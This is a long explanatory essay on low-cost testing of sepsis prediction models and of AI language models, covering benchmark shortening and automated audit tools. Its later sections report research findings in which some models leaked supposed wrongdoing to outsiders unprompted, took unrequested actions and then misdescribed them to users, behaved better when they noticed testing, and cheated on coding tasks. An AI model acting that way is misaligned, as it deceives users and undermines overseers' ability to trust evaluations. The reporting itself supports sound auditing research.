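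The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, a sensitivity of 33%. It also raised more than 6,000 false alarms, so only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In most of the sepsis cases it flagged, doctors had already started antibiotics in time. It flagged only 183 patients whose treatment was late, or one in every 38 patients flagged.

Epic had calculated its model's accuracy correctly for the definition of sepsis it used. According to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by raising an alert when the doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer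 to that of the federal health agencies and ignored scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. A small hospital that read only Epic's information sheet could not have known how much the definition mattered.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better than the original at all four.

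| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model had its highest AUC at MetroHealth, a "safety net" hospital (one that treats many poor and uninsured patients). So a model does not necessarily work worse where patients have less money. But all four hospital systems had tuned the model before using it, and many small hospitals have nobody to do that.

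### Why one model gives different results

The patients are one reason. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, describes a comparison of the original model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient visits. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases, which would include many small ones.

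*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs for the nine hospitals ranging from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of admissions, had the two lowest AUCs. A single test for the whole network would have hidden these differences, which is a reason to be wary of the survey answers from hospitals that belong to systems.

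The share of correct flags also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had a higher AUC than Oregon but a lower share of correct flags, because fewer than 2% of its patients had sepsis, compared with about 6% in Oregon. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's rate of sepsis and the same error rates, about half of its flags would have been correct. A hospital where sepsis is rare is likely to get many false alarms even from a good model.

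A hospital's routines also affect the result. The second version cannot score patients reliably in the first hour unless it has a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they produce one. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour without a blood count, so the model could not have warned anyone in time. A rural hospital with no laboratory staff at night might have the same problem.

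Finally, the cut-off for an alert has to suit the hospital. At Emory a cut-off of 37 caught 60% of cases, but at Michigan it had to be 14. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more patients.

Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's models and found that the models for readmission and end-of-life care, like the one for sepsis, performed worse than the company had reported. For end-of-life care, the AUC was 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic had reported. The model that predicts sudden deterioration performed about as well as Epic had said. Most of the studies took place at university hospitals, so they provide only weak evidence of how the models perform in a 25-bed hospital.

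### What a small hospital can test by itself

Even if it had the money, a small hospital, like the lender with 20 staff, would see too few people from minorities to test for bias. It would also have too few sepsis patients to measure the model's accuracy precisely. Suppose, with invented figures, that it admits 1,000 people a year, 30 of them develop sepsis, and the model catches 18. The observed sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could easily be between about 42% and 75%. The hospital would need many years of records for a precise estimate, and Epic might replace the model before then.

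A simple test can also produce the wrong result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. It first used one score per stay, as many studies do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one.

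Tuttle and colleagues then judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce the burden on staff, the AUC fell to 0.53. They say neither method is right for every purpose, but a hospital that used only the first, easier one might buy a system that its nurses would soon ignore.

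The AUC also differed by age. It was 0.87 for patients under 34 but 0.75 for those over 69, who were ten times as likely to develop sepsis. The average would therefore be too optimistic for the ageing populations that many rural hospitals serve.

Small hospitals can still do some useful checks. A nurse with a spreadsheet could count the alerts per shift and how many led to treatment, and look up whether the model flagged last year's 30 sepsis patients. These checks would reveal a major failure, such as software that never receives the laboratory results, but not a moderate loss of accuracy or a bias against a small group.

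### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, which need accreditation to bill insurers. In September 2025 it published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of clinicians, companies and others. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up a governance structure for AI, ask vendors how they tested their products, monitor performance, look for bias, train staff, protect patients' data and report safety problems confidentially.

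The guidance makes some allowance for hospitals with fewer resources. A hospital can give the work to an existing committee, and the person in charge should have expertise in AI "if available". Hospitals should adjust monitoring to the risk and the setting, checking tools that influence treatment more often than those that help with paperwork. The vendor or another outside company can help with monitoring.

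*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) points out that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that the smaller ones may be unable to manage an independent bias audit. It describes the guidance as perhaps "aspirational" for many hospitals. The guidance isn't yet a condition of accreditation, but a court could use it to judge whether a hospital took reasonable care. A hospital that could not afford to follow it might then lose a lawsuit, although courts may take limited resources into account.

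The Joint Commission followed up with a voluntary certificate in June 2026, and CHAI published playbooks for putting the guidance into practice. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, more than 100 healthcare organisations, including community health centres, helped write the playbooks. William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that hospitals at any stage of AI governance could adopt the certificate.

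The certificate, like Britain's draft questionnaire, covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular product works. The organisations that apply are probably those that already take the most care, as with Cyber Essentials.

### Shared laboratories and vendors' disclosures

Palmieri and colleagues question why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. A hospital can rely on a state licence instead of re-examining every doctor it hires, but no agency licenses AI in the same way. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, concentrates on software that acts without a doctor's involvement, and would need a much bigger budget to cover the rest.

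CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories that would test AI products for hospitals. The Biden administration supported the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. The concern is that CHAI, a coalition with many industry members, could act as an unofficial regulator and protect the dominant vendors. A small company might struggle to pay for tests that Epic could afford. Public funding, or laboratories without vendors on their boards, would reduce this risk, but neither is available.

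The comparison with a doctor's licence also has a limit. A laboratory could have found that Epic's first model depended on a poor definition of sepsis, and measured bias in a sample large enough to detect it, but it could not have given one AUC that was true of all nine hospitals in the network. It would need to report results separately for different kinds of hospital and collect data from rural hospitals as well as the university hospitals that usually take part in research.

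Vendors could provide some of the same information themselves. From January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 required vendors of certified health record software to give hospitals details of the predictive models they supplied, such as the data used to build them and how they had been tested for validity and fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing this requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation. Disclosure costs a small hospital little, but somebody there has to understand it, and a figure like Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 would have reassured most readers.

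Without such a rule, hospitals have to bargain for the information. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise them to ask whether a vendor will tune or test its product on patients like theirs. A chain of 50 hospitals can make this a condition of the contract, but a single rural hospital has little leverage over the company that stores all its records.

### Whether a short check protects patients at poor hospitals

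Many people would say that a short local check is better than none. Others fear that if poor hospitals only have to do a short check, their patients will be the least protected. Both can be right, because a short check can protect patients better than no check but less well than a full assessment.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 small hospitals use a model that works badly at 20 of them. A short check would reveal the fault at eight of those 20, and a full test would reveal it at 16. If the hospitals would otherwise do no testing, the short check protects patients at eight of them. But if they could get a full test from a laboratory or a larger neighbouring hospital, using only the short check leaves patients at eight others exposed to a fault that the full test would have found.

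The check could also change how many hospitals use the model. If a reassuring standard persuaded another 100 hospitals to adopt the model, with the same rate of faults, 24 hospitals would have an undetected fault, compared with 20 when nobody checked. This would not necessarily be bad, since the model would work properly at 80 of the new hospitals. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that a lack of technology at rural and independent hospitals can lead to worse care. A full test that few of them could afford might keep useful software from their patients.

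The fear that a lighter standard would entrench inequality is more convincing over the long term. Independent hospitals already test least. If a regulator told them that a short check was enough, their managers would find it harder to justify spending more, and vendors would have less reason to help. Palmieri and colleagues expect the present arrangement, in which each hospital must manage on its own, to widen disparities in safety. A lighter standard would formally accept those disparities, much as the legal relief for small firms in Colorado would have formally accepted weaker protection for their customers.

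Holding every hospital to the full standard would not remove the disparity either, since a rule would not give small hospitals data scientists or more patients. But hospitals that use the same model can share much of the work of testing it. The WHO did not have this option when it chose a simple scheme for low-resource clinics, because each patient needs a separate diagnosis. A laboratory could decide how to define sepsis, measure the model's accuracy and bias on a large sample, and suggest cut-offs for different kinds of hospital. A small hospital would then only have to check that its own data reached the model, that the alerts were manageable and that the model was not missing obvious cases. This would be much safer than relying on a short local check alone.

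Who pays for the testing affects how far a hospital can trust the result. If vendors paid, they would spread the cost over hundreds of customers, so a small hospital would pay far less than for its own audit. But vendors would also have a reason to choose definitions that flatter their products. Their figures can still be accurate. Epic's own results for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, were within the range that Wong, Currey and colleagues later found, but a hospital could know this only because independent researchers had repeated the test. A sensible arrangement would therefore have vendors pay into a common fund while somebody else chose the laboratory, set the method and published the results.

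Publication would protect patients only if hospitals or vendors acted on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

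## Shortened benchmarks and automated audits of AI models

Nobody has measured how much a short check of a sepsis model would miss, but researchers can measure this for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Thousands of these models have answered the same long tests, known as benchmarks, so anyone can delete questions from the results and see how the scores change. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

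### Item response theory

Psychologists have long had a method for shortening tests called item response theory, which is also used for exams such as the SAT. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a test-taker gets an item right depends on their ability, the item's difficulty, and how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones (its discrimination).

Chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

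Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The table applies the formula to three invented items and four invented models.

| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Ability −0.5 | Ability 0.5 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 27% | 73% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
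| B | 0 | 0.5 | 44% | 56% | 82% | 88% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 50% | 88% |

Suppose only the two weaker models exist when somebody shortens the test. Item A separates them well, item B separates them slightly, and both models nearly always fail item C. The sensible choice is to keep A and drop B and C.

Nobody knows the abilities and difficulties in advance, so a program estimates them by finding the values that best fit a record of which models got which items right. A new model answers only the short form. The program estimates the model's ability from those answers, uses the formula to predict its answers to the remaining items, and combines the actual and predicted answers into an estimate of the full score.

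### From 14,000 questions to 100

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language models, using results from 395 of them. They grouped MMLU's questions by difficulty and the abilities they required, then kept one representative question from each group. With 100 questions, they could estimate a model's score on all 14,000 with an average error of about two percentage points, and almost never more than four.

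In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used data on more than 5,000 models to shorten six benchmarks, including MMLU. They removed items that were too easy or on which results hardly varied between models, cut each benchmark to 350 items by repeated random sampling, and used item response theory to pick the most informative of those. This left 858 of 28,632 items. Scores estimated from the remaining items were typically off by 1.24 percentage points for a single benchmark and 0.58 for the average of all six.

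Such short forms work because most questions are redundant. A model that does well on science questions tends to do well on other subjects. In Kipnis and colleagues' data, a single underlying ability correlated at 0.94 with the total score. A few ratings captured most of the overall severity of personality disorder for the same reason.

An adaptive test can be shorter still, because it chooses each question based on the answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, so a model that keeps answering correctly should get harder questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) proposes such tests as an alternative to fixed benchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues tried a simple version, which improved their estimates but took more than five minutes to run, compared with a few seconds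 for the fixed version. Adaptive tests would also suit an auditor who worries that a provider has trained its model on the published questions. But two models no longer answer the same questions, so outsiders must trust the statistics to compare them.

Another approach skips some benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. It also estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different prediction methods disagree. Scores may be hard to predict on a benchmark that resembles no other or that has been run on few models, and a benchmark for a new kind of danger is likely to have both problems.

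### When the new model is stronger

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from at most 50 questions, across 19 benchmarks. It first tests the methods on models drawn at random from the same pool as the models used to build them. It then builds the methods on the weaker half of the models and tests them on the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

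| Method, with 50 questions | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample, with a formula fitted to earlier models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 such samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Random sample, with a statistical correction from earlier models | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The methods that were most accurate for similar models were among the least accurate for stronger ones. Their formulas reflect how weak models' answers correlate, which is a poor guide to a model that gets most of the hard questions right. The *tinyBenchmarks* method lost its advantage over a random sample, but its accuracy did not collapse. The random sample did equally well in both tests because it uses no information about earlier models.

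The invented items above show how a short form can go wrong. If it contained only item A, the models with abilities of 3 and 4 would both answer correctly almost every time and be rated equal. Item C would have distinguished them, but it looked useless when every available model always failed it.

Maia Polo and colleagues had found little loss of accuracy on newer models. But they split their models by date, and newer models aren't always better. In Zhang and colleagues' harder test, by contrast, every model outperformed all the models used to build the formulas. Maia Polo and colleagues also warned that a rapid rise in ability could cause errors, and advised updating the questions regularly. A regulator that adopted a short form would therefore still need somebody to run the full benchmark on new models from time to time.

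Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method of selecting questions beats a random sample of twice the size. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 gave 4.0. For similar models, the best method with 50 questions had a lower average error than 100 random questions (2.7 points against 3.3). Still, an auditor facing a new model of unknown ability would do better to ask more random questions than to rely on a smaller selected set.

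### Rare failures and average scores

All these errors concern the average score, but a short form can estimate that accurately and still miss dangerous answers. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice on 20 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions (invented figures). Dropping all 20 would change its score by about 0.2 points. A random sample of 100 questions would have only an 18% chance of including any of them.

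Choosing the most informative questions can make this worse. Kipnis and colleagues removed items that models got right more than 95% of the time, which is reasonable when ranking models on science and mathematics. On a safety benchmark, the same rule would remove a request for help with a poisoning if nearly every earlier model had refused it, and a new model that agreed to help would then pass the short form.

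The number of tests also limits what an auditor can rule out. If a chatbot makes no dangerous errors in 100 random tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 tests without a failure. One compromise would be to ask fewer questions about general ability but keep every question about grave harm, and report the results on harm separately so that a good average could not hide them.

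### What it costs to test an agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and correcting its mistakes. It calls the model at every step, so one task can cost far more than one multiple-choice question. The figures below are mainly the fees model companies charge for use, and exclude the cost of the researchers' time.

| Source | What it covers | Fees |
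|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) | One agent on eight benchmarks | About $800 (median) |
| *EarlyEval* (2026) | One run of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | Several hundred dollars |
| *EarlyEval* | One run of SWE-bench Multimodal, a related test | Over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models |
| *PBT-Bench* (2026) | Eight models on a test of finding software bugs, 4,800 attempts in all | $2,288 |

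Even a small firm could pay $800 once, but developers repeat such tests dozens of times while they improve a system, and a careful deployer would repeat them after every update.

*EarlyEval* reduces the cost of evaluation by predicting partway through a task whether the agent will succeed, and stopping the run once the prediction is certain enough. On three benchmarks, this saved many steps while largely preserving each agent's success rate and the overall ranking. Stopping early would be a risky way to look for harm, though. An agent that was clearly going to fix a bug might also delete a customer's files in the last step, and the evaluation would miss it because the run had already been stopped.

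### One model examines another

In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a free tool called Petri that automates much of an examiner's work. A researcher describes a situation in a paragraph or so. An "auditor" model simulates a user, documents and tools, and holds a long conversation with the model under test. A "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery, and picks out the worst cases for people to read.

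Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models in 111 situations. Several models, acting as agents in fictional companies, reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea. A fixed list of multiple-choice questions would probably not reveal this kind of failure.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 situations and used two auditor models and three judges from different companies. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4, from xAI, deceived users unusually often, typically by taking an action nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it. Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in 2026, partly because it was rating its own products alongside its rivals'. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of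 its tests of whether models sabotage AI research.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool that measures how common a known problem is. A researcher names a behaviour, and the tool writes and runs many different situations that might provoke it, then reports how often it occurred.

### How far to trust an automated audit

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom in two ways. First, they scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs best, with a correlation of 0.86, although they had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. Second, they gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways and tested whether Bloom could distinguish the altered models from ordinary ones. It could for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion,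 which the ordinary model engaged in just as much.

The results depended heavily on the auditor model. For one of the odd behaviours, the scores of altered and ordinary models differed by about six points on a ten-point scale with most auditor models, but by only about one point with GPT-5. Two honest auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same product. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that results can also depend on the background information given to the auditor model. Agreement among its three judge models ranged from 0.63 for compliance with harmful requests to 0.75 for flattery, where 1 is perfect.

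Petri normally generates new details each time an audit is repeated. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes it hard to compare repeated runs or to find out which detail caused a model to misbehave.

Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and filtered out implausible details, and Claude models remarked on being tested less often, with a median reduction of 47%. But the opportunities to misbehave also became less obvious, and some models overlooked them. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor model real instructions, tools and code. Their measure of how well a test passes for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the models cheated on their tasks about as often as before. This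 is mildly reassuring about the earlier results, at least for cheating on programming tasks.

### Can a small deployer run one?

The software is free, but running it means paying fees to the model companies. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the standard audit has more than 170 situations of up to 30 turns each, and takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend". The fees are still tiny compared with the cost of employing a team of experts.

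Skill is a bigger obstacle than money. Someone has to install the software, connect it to three models from the command line and choose suitable situations. Model companies may block an account that sends too many harmful requests. Anthropic advises reading the transcripts carefully as well as the scores. At ten minutes each, 170 transcripts would take about 28 hours. A town council with one IT officer could perhaps test a few situations, but not complete the whole audit.

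Using a small model as the judge to save money is unwise. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small models that users can run on their own machines. Their scores correlated with people's at only 0.28 and 0.34, and both were too generous. They agreed better with each other, at 0.53, so a deployer that compared their results might trust them too much. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

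Petri also works only on language models, so it can test a chatbot that answers tenants' questions but not the scoring systems that lenders, employers and hospitals use. Its standard situations concern general dangers, and a council would have to write its own to find out whether the chatbot knows the local housing rules. Automated audits therefore make a deep examination much cheaper for a software firm or an association of councils that has a few technical staff, while a single small deployer would mostly benefit from examinations that others have done.

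### Four levels of assurance

Deployers who rely on someone else's audit need to know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors do | What they can still miss | Cost |
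|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test the system from outside, read documents, interview key staff | Any deliberate concealment, and practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Repeat some of the company's own tests, inspect records of decisions, check that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
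| 3, high | Several years | Monitor all major activities continuously, with full access to models and staff | Deception that involves the monitoring system itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Verify hardware and tamper-evident records, inspect without warning | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already carry out level 1 audits, but that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Several of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they might gain from more auditing.

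The levels differ mainly in how much auditors take on trust. At level 1 they largely accept what the company tells them, so "we found no evidence of danger" is a much weaker statement than at level 3. A deployer that sees only the word "audited" cannot tell which level the audit was.

Even a thorough audit may not stay accurate for long, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

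### One deep audit and many short checks

Auditing the provider is the cheaper option. If 20,000 organisations use a model, a $600,000 audit costs $30 for each of them. Few of them could get the access needed to do the audit themselves. At level 2, for instance, auditors can switch off a model's safeguards to see what it would do without them, and no provider would let 20,000 customers do that.

A deep audit is also the better place to look for rare failures, because auditors can run thousands of tests and concentrate on the gravest harms. A deployer's staff, on the other hand, know things that the provider's auditors cannot know:

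- the instructions and documents that the deployer has given the system;
- the people who use it, including their languages and the questions they ask;
- what the system can do locally, such as send letters or change records;
- whether staff check its answers or simply pass them on.

Any of these can turn a sound model into a harmful service, much as a sepsis model that worked in one hospital failed in another. If a council loads last year's income limits into its housing chatbot, families who qualify for a home could get the answer that they don't, even if the model passed every honesty and accuracy test its developer's auditors ran.

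The council could find this fault without technical skill. A housing officer could put 20 typical questions to the chatbot and compare its answers with the current rules. The officer has an 88% chance of seeing at least one mistake if the chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, but only an 18% chance if it gets one in a hundred wrong.

Many deployers also get their model through another firm, not directly from the developer. The council probably bought its chatbot from a software company that added its own instructions and tools to a frontier developer's model. An audit of the developer would not cover those additions, and the council may be unable to inspect them. The software company is the obvious party to test them. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an add-on to Petri, can help because it tests a model inside the software customers use, with its real instructions and tools.

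A serious weakness of this arrangement is that every deployer inherits whatever the deep audit missed. If 20,000 organisations each ran a poor test of their own, some might find a fault by luck, but none would if they all relied on one certificate and stopped looking. The deployers' checks reduce this risk only if somebody collects the results. If 500 councils using the same chatbot each asked 20 different questions, together they would have 10,000 answers. A fault that affected one answer in a hundred would appear about 100 times, although most councils would have seen it once or not at all.
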